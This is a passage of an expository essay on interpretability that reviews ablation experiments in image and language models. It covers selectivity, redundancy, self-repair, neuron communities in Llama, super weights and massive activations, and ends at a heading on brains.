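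Many other units behaved like the bed unit. Deleting any single unit changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, the deletion lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on the waterfall category, after the deletion of a unit that responded to waterfalls.

The worst loss among 365 categories would be fairly large even if the damage fell at random, so the experiment needed a control. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back, which deletes a mixture of units instead of a single one. The worst losses were smaller for these mixtures than for real units. I think this is the paper's most important result because it shows that the damage is concentrated along the neuron axes.

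The two papers are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, but selectivity is a weak guide to a unit's importance even on their measure. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original experiment, report a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and its worst category loss. Losses are counted as negative numbers, so more selective units tended to cause larger losses, but selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation (0.22 squared is about 0.05). Some highly selective units were critical for one category, but many others were unimportant.

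Later experiments mostly support this mixed picture. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that deleting highly selective units causes only small losses, and only in some cases. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a digit classifier with just 20 units in its first hidden layer, where single deletions have much larger effects. The most damaging deletion lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, mainly because the network could no longer recognise most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Another unit mattered almost only for the digit 1, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. The less selective unit was therefore more important, at least for overall accuracy. Four of the 20 units hardly mattered. Deleting a different unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved the recognition of 5s by 5.7 points, which shows that a unit can help with some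 inputs and interfere with others.

An ablation test can show whether a finished network depends on its selective neurons, but not whether it needed to develop them. Researchers tested this more directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for having either less or more selective neurons (Meta AI, 2020). Networks could lose much of their selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, but they performed worse when selectivity was increased.

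Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, identified units in image networks that respond most to faces, bodies or places, and tested whether those units are needed to predict activity in the corresponding regions of the human brain. Removing all of them had little effect on the predictions, and using only them made the predictions considerably worse. However, the researchers fitted a new prediction model after each removal, and this model could draw the missing information from the remaining units. The result therefore shows that the information was available elsewhere in the network, but not whether the network could still do its task without those units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence about importance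 for the task.

### How much can language models lose?

Language models have far more neurons than these classifiers, so we should expect removing one random neuron to matter even less. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied four small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them has 250,880 neurons. Mishra measured the loss on the reasoning text, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct next token. Removing random groups of between 1% and 10% of the neurons raised the loss by 0.007 to 0.085. An increase of 0.085 means that the probability of the correct token fell by only about 8% on average.

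The damage depended heavily on which neurons were removed. Removing the 1% with the highest importance scores raised the loss by 0.70, which halves the probability of the correct token. That increase is eight times the one caused by the most damaging random group, even though some random groups were ten times larger. Removing the top 10% raised the loss by 1.68. Other groups may be even more damaging, because the scores come from a fast approximation that agreed only moderately with real ablation (a rank correlation of 0.65). In other networks, the critical groups are much smaller. For example, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that removing the one or few neurons tied to a single cell of a Sudoku-like puzzle lowered the logit of the correct digit by 11.4.

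Loss on text is a lenient measure of damage. Mishra also removed attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Accuracy stayed close to its original level at first and then dropped steeply. It had halved by the time 12% to 15% of the heads were gone, even though Mishra removed the heads that seemed least important. The drop was probably steep because every step in a chain of reasoning needs to be right. With 20 steps, reducing the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 93% reduces the chance of a correct answer from 67% to 23%.

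The method of choosing which heads to remove mattered as much as the number removed. When Mishra chose heads by the size of their weights instead, removing 40 of one model's 336 heads cut its accuracy from about 63% to 1.2%. In image classifiers, by contrast, Barrett and colleagues describe the summed size of a feature map's weights as one of the best known signs of its importance. So no single percentage describes how much damage trained networks tolerate. SliceGPT's 25% also came from deleting directions of the residual stream, not neurons.

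Mishra did not retrain the damaged models, and retraining can make a network look far more robust. Meyes and colleagues worked with VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights. They removed a random quarter of the filters (the weight sets that produce feature maps) in one layer, retrained the network, and repeated the procedure. A single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of a layer's filters gone.

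But retraining changes the weights of the surviving neurons, so the recovered network may be doing the task in a new way. Recovery shows that the remaining neurons could learn the task, not that they were already doing it before the damage. Barrett and colleagues also observe that experimenters can remove over 85% of a network's parameters with minimal loss. This doesn't show that a network can lose 85% of its neurons, because parameters are individual weights and a neuron can lose most of its weights and still remain in the network.

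### Spread-out contributions and duplicate neurons

The simplest reason a network survives the removal of a neuron is that the neuron contributed very little. In Mishra's experiments, removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, while the smallest change the set-up could reliably measure was about 0.0001. Mishra also ranked single neurons on two separate halves of the data, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.059. For groups of 100 neurons the correlation was 0.781, so the experiments could show which groups mattered in this model but not which single neurons did.

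Adding up the single-neuron effects didn't predict the group effects either. For all 50 groups that Mishra examined, the single-neuron effects added up to a slight improvement in the model, but removing the whole group made the model worse in 45 cases. Mishra's explanation, that individual effects cancel out, can't fully account for this, because effects that only cancel still add up to the right total. Either the effect of losing a neuron depends on which other neurons are present, or the individual measurements are wrong. The individual effects are below the measurement floor, so a tiny systematic error repeated a hundred times could produce the same mismatch.

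There is better evidence that effects depend on other neurons in the small digit network of Meyes and colleagues. Removing two units together did more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. That is what we would expect if the two partly duplicate each other, as A and B do in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate. (Extra damage from pairs can also have a duller cause. If an answer leads by 5 points and each neuron supplies 3 of them, either loss is harmless for accuracy and the two together are not.)

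Duplication can also involve many neurons at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with an unusual type of MLP layer. One unit in the layer distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words such as "house". Ablating this unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001. But removing the whole direction in the layer's output that separates the two kinds of word did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The paper describes the unit as redundant rather than irrelevant, and recommends that experimenters ablate directions instead of units.

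The experiment suggests that many units contribute to the same distinction, but the recommendation seems too strong to me, because removing a direction can also have a small effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) looks at how GPT-2, an early language model, chooses between two names. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Removing the five directions most selective for particular names lowered the average margin between the two names only from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still chose the right name in 98.4% of cases. As with the bed unit, the effect depended on the input. Removing one such direction lowered the margin by 0.67 on prompts where its own name was the right answer and had practically no effect on the others. Measuring directions instead of neurons therefore doesn't eliminate redundancy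 or the problem of averaging over the wrong inputs.

### Dropout and normalisation

Some training methods deliberately encourage redundancy. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, so a network can't do well if it depends on any one of them. Copying a piece of information across several neurons can protect it. With a dropout rate of 30% and three copies, all three are off at once in only 0.3³ = 2.7% of steps. If an experimenter later deletes 70% of the neurons at random, the chance of losing all three rises to 0.7³ ≈ 34%.

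Morcos and colleagues predicted this pattern and tested it on digit classifiers trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. All of the networks tolerated random deletion of neurons up to about the rate used in training. Beyond that rate, networks that had memorised shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those trained on true labels held up much better. The dropout rate made little difference to networks trained on true labels. So dropout protects against roughly the amount of damage seen in training, but it doesn't explain why networks that generalise tolerate so much more.

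Zhou and colleagues trained their place classifier with dropout on the last convolutional layer, randomly switching off half of its feature maps. Deleting one unit from the trained network then reduced accuracy on any single category much less, because dropout had spread the information about each category across the layer. Fewer of the layer's units responded to a recognisable concept. The network was also 2% less accurate, and units in the previous layer became more important for individual categories. How much a network depends on individual neurons can therefore vary with training, even when the architecture is the same.

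Batch normalisation has a similar effect. During training, it rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples. Morcos and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained this way tolerated considerably more deletions. Their units were less selective for single categories, yet carried more information about the categories in total. After training, batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages, so it can't readjust the surviving units after a deletion, and the extra tolerance must come from what the network learned.

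The normalisation in a transformer responds immediately to a deletion. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length, so removing a contribution that made the stream longer scales up everything that remains. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the "cat" score is the first coordinate divided by the length, which is 0.6. Deleting a neuron that contributes (1, 1.5) leaves (5, 6.5). If the model still divided by 10, the score would fall to 0.5. But the new length is about 8.2, so the score is about 0.61, slightly higher than before the deletion.

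### When later components compensate

McGrath and colleagues (2023) named a more striking kind of recovery the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They studied a language model as it recalled facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, they could calculate how much each layer contributes directly to the answer's score.

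McGrath and colleagues recorded each layer's direct contribution to the answer's score in the intact model, then replaced the output of one attention layer and let all the later layers run on the altered residual stream. A later attention layer contributed more than it had in the intact model, which made up part of the loss. The score therefore fell by less than the replaced layer had contributed, which is how much it would have fallen if the later layers had behaved as before. The researchers also found late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score. Such layers can reduce the loss just by subtracting less when the answer's lead is smaller.

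The recovery happens within a single run and the weights stay the same, so no learning takes place. The model also doesn't need a mechanism for detecting damage. For example, a later neuron that computes ReLU(3 − a) outputs 0 when neuron a is at 3, and 3 when neuron a is at 0, whether a was disabled or is just silent on that input. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in models trained without dropout, which would otherwise be an obvious reason for a model to develop such backups.

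Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Later components often compensated for part of the removed head's effect, but this repair was unreliable, restoring little on some prompts and overcompensating on others. Hu and colleagues take this variation as a warning that an intervention's effect reflects both the part that was changed and how later components respond.

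Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation, which works like the example with (6, 8) above. Another part came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes to the stream, and so cancel less when the head is removed. If a head adds 3 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 2, removing the head lowers the score by only 1, because the neuron no longer subtracts its 2. It is debatable whether this counts as "repair", since the neuron has only stopped cancelling something that is no longer there.

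Both experiments removed attention layers or heads, not individual neurons in MLP layers. A head writes many numbers to the residual stream at once, whereas a neuron can only scale one fixed vector, so later components may have much less to respond to when a neuron disappears. The neuron ablations by Mishra and in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* don't settle the matter, because they measured only the final change in the predictions. That leaves self-repair after the loss of a single neuron plausible but much less well supported than self-repair after the loss of a head. (In models of spiking brain cells, the surviving neurons can compensate for lost ones by a different mechanism.)

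### Idle, redundant or compensated?

When ablating a neuron barely changes the network's output, comparing the ablation's total and direct effects helps to show whether the neuron was idle, redundant or compensated for. The total effect is the change in the output when everything after the neuron recalculates without it. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its original activation, so that the output loses only the neuron's own contribution.

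In a transformer, the direct effect is easy to calculate. The experimenter keeps the final normalisation at its original value and uses the final weights to convert what the neuron adds to the residual stream into a contribution to each token's logit. Calculating the total effect requires a second run of the model.

Suppose "cat" leads by 5 points in each of four networks, and an experimenter sets neuron a to zero in each one. All four networks still answer "cat".

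| Role of neuron a | Direct effect on the lead | Total effect on the lead | What a further test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is silent on this input | 0 | 0 | It may matter on inputs where it is active |
| Neurons a and b each add 3 | −3 | −3 | Removing both turns a lead of 5 into a deficit of 1 |
| A later neuron adds 3 if a or b is active | 0 | 0 | Removing both costs 3 |
| It adds 3, and a later neuron adds ReLU(3 − a) | −3 | 0 | Removing a while holding the later neuron at 0 costs 3 |

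Compensation is easy to recognize in the last row because the direct effect is large and the total effect is zero. The second row would look the same to an experimenter who recorded only the answer, but the lead shows that the neuron's contribution is gone. The first and third rows are harder to tell apart because both effects are zero in each, even though one neuron is idle and the other has a duplicate. Checking whether a was active on this input can rule out the first row, and removing a together with b reveals the duplicate. Finding b is difficult in a large model because even one layer contains millions of possible pairs.

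A direct effect of zero doesn't mean a neuron is useless, either. Many neurons in early layers influence the answer only through later ones, and their total effect can be large. For these neurons it makes more sense to measure the effect on an intermediate quantity, such as the input to the later neuron in the third row. The difference between total and direct effects can also mislead, because it adds up all the downstream changes. If one later neuron makes up 3 points and another loses 3 because it depended on a, the difference is zero even though compensation took place.

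Even a large total effect shows only that a neuron matters. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from a causal role. To test for a role, they recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which results should change and which should stay the same. The bed unit passes a rough version of this test. If it detects beds, deleting it should harm recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels much more than recognition of places without beds, and Zhou and colleagues found that it did.

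## When do one or two neurons decide the answer?

A network can tolerate the random loss of many neurons and still depend heavily on a few particular ones. If removing any one of those few changes the answer, researchers can identify them by ablating neurons one at a time. Sometimes, though, removing two neurons together does harm even though removing either one alone does not.

### Removing two neurons together

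To find out whether two neurons i and j depend on each other, an experimenter measures three effects and compares them:

I(i, j) = effect of removing both − effect of removing i − effect of removing j

This quantity is the pair interaction. It is zero if the two effects simply add up, positive if removing both does more damage than the sum, and negative if it does less. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 5 points in three different networks:

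| How neurons a and b support "cat" | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Effect of removing both | I(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later neuron adds 6 if either is active | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Each adds 3 directly | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| A later neuron adds 6 only if both are active | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

In every row, removing both neurons makes "dog" win by 1 point. The first row is an OR gate, which single ablations miss completely. In the second row, "cat" still wins after removing either neuron but not after removing both, so the pair decides the answer even though its interaction is zero.

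The interaction also depends on how the experimenter measures damage. In the second row, the KL divergence is 0.10 after removing either neuron and 1.27 after removing both, which gives an interaction of 1.07 instead of 0. This happens even though the neurons' contributions add exactly, because the divergence hardly grows while "cat" is well ahead and grows quickly once the lead is gone.

Testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three neurons can trigger the 6 points, removing any two of them has no effect, and all the pair interactions are zero. The 6 points disappear only when all three are removed. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and each additional neuron doubles the number, so testing every subset is practical only for small groups chosen in advance.

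### Finding groups of neurons in Llama

Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran the model on 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope of the log probability of the model's top answer with respect to that activation, ignoring the sign. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 scores 0.6. The score estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant as the activation falls.

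The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together. They linked two neurons if the pair appeared together at least five times and far more often than expected from their separate frequencies. A standard network-clustering algorithm then divided the linked neurons into groups, which the researchers call communities. They ran the algorithm at six levels of fineness and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

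To check the scores, the researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 that another team had already linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons included 61% of those linked to addition and 93% of those linked to questions about weekdays.

A community then had to be necessary and sufficient, as defined earlier, on prompts not used to find it. In a third test, zeroing all the MLP neurons in the community's layers except the always-on ones had to change the prediction. Without this test, any group could look sufficient on prompts where the prediction doesn't depend on those layers.

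At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. A pass can involve just one layer, in which case a few neurons account for what that layer contributes, but the other 31 layers may still contribute a lot. On 8.7% of prompts, a single community accounted for the contributions of at least four layers, and on 3.3% it did so for at least twelve.

For comparison, Shilov and colleagues shuffled the neurons between communities within each layer, keeping every community's size and layers the same. In a separate run with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.9%. The grouping therefore matters, but 3% is fairly high for random groups. The shuffled groups still contain neurons that scored highly on many prompts, and thousands of groups are tried on several combinations of layers, so some probably pass because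 of one strong neuron.

The communities mostly handle small, local choices. A language model sorted the communities found at one level of fineness by function, though some of its labels may be wrong. It classed 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other", and 20% as suppressing or promoting particular words. Grammar accounted for only 3% of communities but 15% of the prompts that the classified communities covered, while retrieval and computation accounted for about 3% of those prompts. The remaining 90% of all prompts may depend on larger groups, or on small groups that the method missed. For example, Shilov and colleagues intervened only at the last token, so they couldn't find groups that work across several positions.

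### The word after "an"

One community consists of six neurons in six different layers. They make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top answer is "essential", with a probability of 75%. When the six neurons are set to zero, the top answer is "crucial", with a probability of 33%. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the community produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping the six neurons and four always-on ones, while zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, produced a median KL divergence of 0.053.

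Shilov and colleagues then removed every possible subset of the community's six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed its tests. They had already ablated all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. This had heavily damaged the model, so the divergence was 0.06 before they removed any member of the community.

Removing any single neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. Each neuron alone changes the divergence by at most about 0.01, so the interaction between the neurons in layers 5 and 14 adds close to 0.6 to the divergence. An experimenter who tested one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of them was necessary.

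This looks like the first row of the table above, in which one neuron takes over for another. But the second row, where contributions just add up, could explain it equally well. Suppose that without the community the model favours words starting with a consonant by 4.5 logits. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 each add 4.5 to the vowel side, the one in layer 12 adds 2, and the other three add 2.5 between them. Vowel words then lead by 9 when all six neurons are present. Treating vowel words and consonant words as two competing answers gives the right-hand column:

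| Neurons removed | Measured KL divergence | Divergence if the contributions simply add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 0.13 |
| All six | 4.56 | 4.51 |

The contributions in this example were chosen to fit the measurements, so the close match doesn't prove that the real neurons work this way. But it does show that the measurements can be explained without any neuron responding to the loss of another. Shilov and colleagues call the pattern "redundant voting". A candidate who leads by nine votes still wins after losing four supporters, but losing five more would erase the lead. Measuring the margin between vowel words and consonant words would help to distinguish the two explanations.

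We also can't tell from this experiment how redundant the six neurons are in the intact model, because some of the neurons the researchers had ablated might have helped compensate for the loss of a pair, and others might have made its effects worse. The results from the 8,000 prompts are weak evidence for the second possibility. Zeroing the community alone produced a larger median divergence (4.99) than zeroing it along with nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers (3.15).

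One community that isn't redundant consists of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one example, the prompt mentions malware disguised as "Delta.exe" and later breaks off at "should check the". The intact model continues with "Delta", but without the seven neurons it continues with "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If a model had been nearly certain of the right token, that increase would mean the token's probability fell to about 0.06%. The researchers had again ablated the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, so the neuron may be less critical when those neurons are intact.

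### Scar or Simba?

Goodfire had earlier published a demonstration with Qwen3-32B, a larger open model. According to Yavuz, the model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After 18 neurons are removed, it answers "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. The random control shows that these neurons matter, but not whether the model needs all 18 or whether another group could have done the same.

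Yavuz tried to answer those questions in three much smaller models, with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer flips if the model then gives "Simba" a higher score than "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12:

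| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over all questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
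| Pairs of neurons with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Patching the 12 selected neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The flip rarely required all 12 selected neurons, and in eight of the 28 cases a single neuron was enough.

If two subsets share no neurons and each flips the answer, it would be wrong to call either one *the* neurons responsible. Yavuz identified these subsets from the scores and didn't check what the model would write after patching them.

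How often separate groups of neurons can each flip the answer depends heavily on the margin. Suppose each of 12 neurons can shift the margin by 1 point. If the right answer leads by 2, any three neurons can flip it, so the 12 neurons form four separate groups that can each do so. If it leads by 7, flipping it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. In Yavuz's data, 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 logits had non-overlapping groups that could each flip the answer, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, but the arithmetic is a good reason to expect the pattern.

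Few pairs of neurons clearly interacted, and adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of larger subsets fairly well. The actual effects were typically about 20% smaller than the sum. Redundancy produces this kind of shortfall when an experimenter patches information in instead of removing it. If either of two neurons is enough to bring in "Simba", patching the second adds nothing and the interaction is negative.

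Pairs may interact more often than Yavuz's count suggests, for two reasons. Rounding errors in the two-step experiments were as large as 0.5 logits in some models, and Yavuz counted only interactions at least three times as large as the rounding error. An interaction of more than 1 logit could go uncounted, even though some of the questions had margins not much larger than that. Yavuz also chose the 12 neurons mainly for their individual effects. That selection would probably have missed two neurons like those in the first row of the first table, which have no effect individually but together cause a 6-point drop. The scores Shilov and colleagues used have the same weakness.

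The patched neurons don't carry only the name "Simba" either. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case, so much of the effect came from the neurons losing their original values. The matching patch had a larger effect, typically shifting the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size. The study has a single author and used at most 11 questions per model, and its results aren't direct evidence about Goodfire's 18 neurons.

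### Neurons that matter equally for every question

Yavuz also ran a simpler experiment that turned out to be a useful warning. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had the same kind of effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. These results might suggest that the selected neurons help the model recall capitals.

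But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The neurons supply a roughly constant signal that the model depends on but that can't distinguish Paris from Stockholm. Resampling activations in this way can reveal this, but comparing the neurons with random ones can't, because random neurons are unimportant.

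### A single weight

The most extreme known case of dependence involves a single weight rather than a whole neuron. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a value of 5.67 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.67 equally likely tokens.) Zeroing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than this one, raised the perplexity only to 6.08.

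Yu and colleagues call it a super weight. They found between one and six in each of the models they list, always in the down-projection of an MLP layer and usually in an early layer. Each super weight connects one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. In Phi-3-mini, all six are output weights of two neurons, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4. Zeroing those two neurons would remove everything they add to the residual stream, including the contributions of all six super weights.

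The neuron has an unusually large activation, which the super weight multiplies into an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the value persists. In Llama-7B, it appears in layer 2 and keeps the same size and position whatever the prompt. Sun and colleagues had described such values in 2024 as massive activations and compared them to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input. Zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%.

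The value sometimes decays suddenly, which *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) attributes to a layer with negative eigenvalues. Roughly, such a layer multiplies the large component by a negative number and adds the result to the stream, which cancels the component.

To test whether the massive activation explains the damage, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight and restored the massive activation. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of what the model had lost. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores after the repair match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The other five scores recovered only 31% of their drop. Perplexity was still 721, and measured by average loss, the repair undid only about a tenth of the damage. The super weight must therefore also have some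 other effect, perhaps through the smaller values it adds at other token positions.

Without the super weight, Llama-7B shifts its predictions towards very common tokens. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises tenfold. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top answer is "the", at 9%.

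In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, including Phi-3-mini. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 60%. The model could apparently still rank four given answers even though it could no longer write. In OLMo-1B, they found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried.

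They then zeroed the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. This is better evidence that size is a poor way to find super weights than it is for their conclusion that not all language models depend on them. The 7,000 harmless weights in Llama-7B also suggest that size is a poor guide. A study that used a different search included three of the five models and found extreme dependence in all three.

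### A handful of coordinates

In that study, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Yu and colleagues added strong noise to a model's input and ranked its internal activations by how much they changed. They then zeroed the activations in that order until the perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they had to zero between 3 and 45 neurons, which they call critical neurons. A 70-billion-parameter model with three of these neurons set to zero answered every question with a row of backslashes.

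Their critical neurons are coordinates of a network component's output. Most are in the down-projection, where each coordinate is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, so they are not neurons in the usual sense. Zeroing one of these removes everything the layer adds to one coordinate of the residual stream, including any massive activation there.

The study also tested ordinary MLP neurons. A neuron's activation in these models is the product of two factors, so zeroing either factor makes the activation zero. Zeroing the ten highest-ranked neurons raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 18 to 74, but that of Llama-3.2-3B only from 13.5 to 16.5. Qin and colleagues call this degradation mild, although the increase in the 1B model means that the probability of the correct token fell to about a quarter of its original value on average.

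They tested every subset of the four critical coordinates in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Coordinates zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The effects of zeroing each of the four coordinates alone add up to 0.09 in average loss, while zeroing all four together raises the loss by 11.4. The pair interactions give almost no indication of this increase, with an interaction of about 0.04 for the first two coordinates. Even a researcher who had tested every coordinate and every pair would have expected the model to keep working.

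The final perplexity of 1.6 million is also much worse than chance. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,000, so the damaged model is assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

The order of removal can make one coordinate look decisive when it isn't. In a distilled 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 74% after Qin and colleagues zeroed one critical coordinate, 46% after they zeroed two, and 0.0005% after three. Zeroing the third coordinate may have had such a large effect only because the other two were already gone.

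Mixture-of-experts models can depend in a similar way on components larger than a neuron. These models contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of particular experts greatly reduces output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning. An expert contains many neurons, though, so this doesn't show that any one neuron is decisive.

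### Do these neurons carry content?

The activations of critical neurons may keep the rest of the network working in its normal range. This explanation fits Qin and colleagues' results better than their conclusion that these neurons control core language functions and that removing them destroys semantic information.

The search found the same three coordinates in one model for 16 texts, on subjects from polar bears to Wall Street and in five languages. In two model families, the same coordinates were critical before and after fine-tuning. Zeroing them ruined performance on all the tasks at once. Because the model needs these coordinates equally for every text, they are unlikely to represent anything about a particular one.

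There is a stronger clue in what happened when they multiplied the critical activations by various factors instead of just zeroing them. The resulting perplexities were:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B (7 coordinates) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

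Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than removing them. If later layers relied on graded information in these coordinates, reversing the sign should do at least as much harm as removing the activations. The models seem to depend mostly on the values being large in magnitude.

The reason may be normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before each layer uses it. In a stream of (1000, 3, 4), where the first coordinate is a massive activation, the length is about 1,000, so the other two coordinates become 0.003 and 0.004. Changing the first coordinate to −1000 leaves them the same, and changing it to 500 doubles them. Changing it to 0 reduces the length to 5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8, which is 200 times larger than the later layers normally receive. This would explain why the sign matters so little and why halving the values is almost harmless,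 but not why the collapse comes so suddenly between 0.5 and 0.3.

Qin and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation. They found the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not a change of scale. The collapse also persisted when they removed normalisation from one layer at a time, but all the other layers were still normalising. They also report that the normalisation values changed by exactly zero after the ablation. This is hard to believe if the values were computed from the model's activations, because its output had collapsed. They may have compared the normalisation layers' fixed weights, which an ablation can't change.

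They mention another possibility, a link to attention sinks. These are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. Removing a massive activation might disrupt these sinks and send attention to the wrong places. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the activation supports the computation without carrying any information about the prompt.

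The massive activation from the super weight in Llama-7B has the same value for every prompt, which is strong evidence that it carries no content. The evidence for the critical coordinates is indirect, because Qin and colleagues scaled their activations but didn't resample them, and resampling is the test that revealed the role of the neurons in the capital-city experiment. If the critical coordinates only keep the network in its normal operating range, replacing their activations with those from another text should do almost no damage, even though zeroing them destroys the model.

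## Do brains keep computing the same thing while their neurons change?

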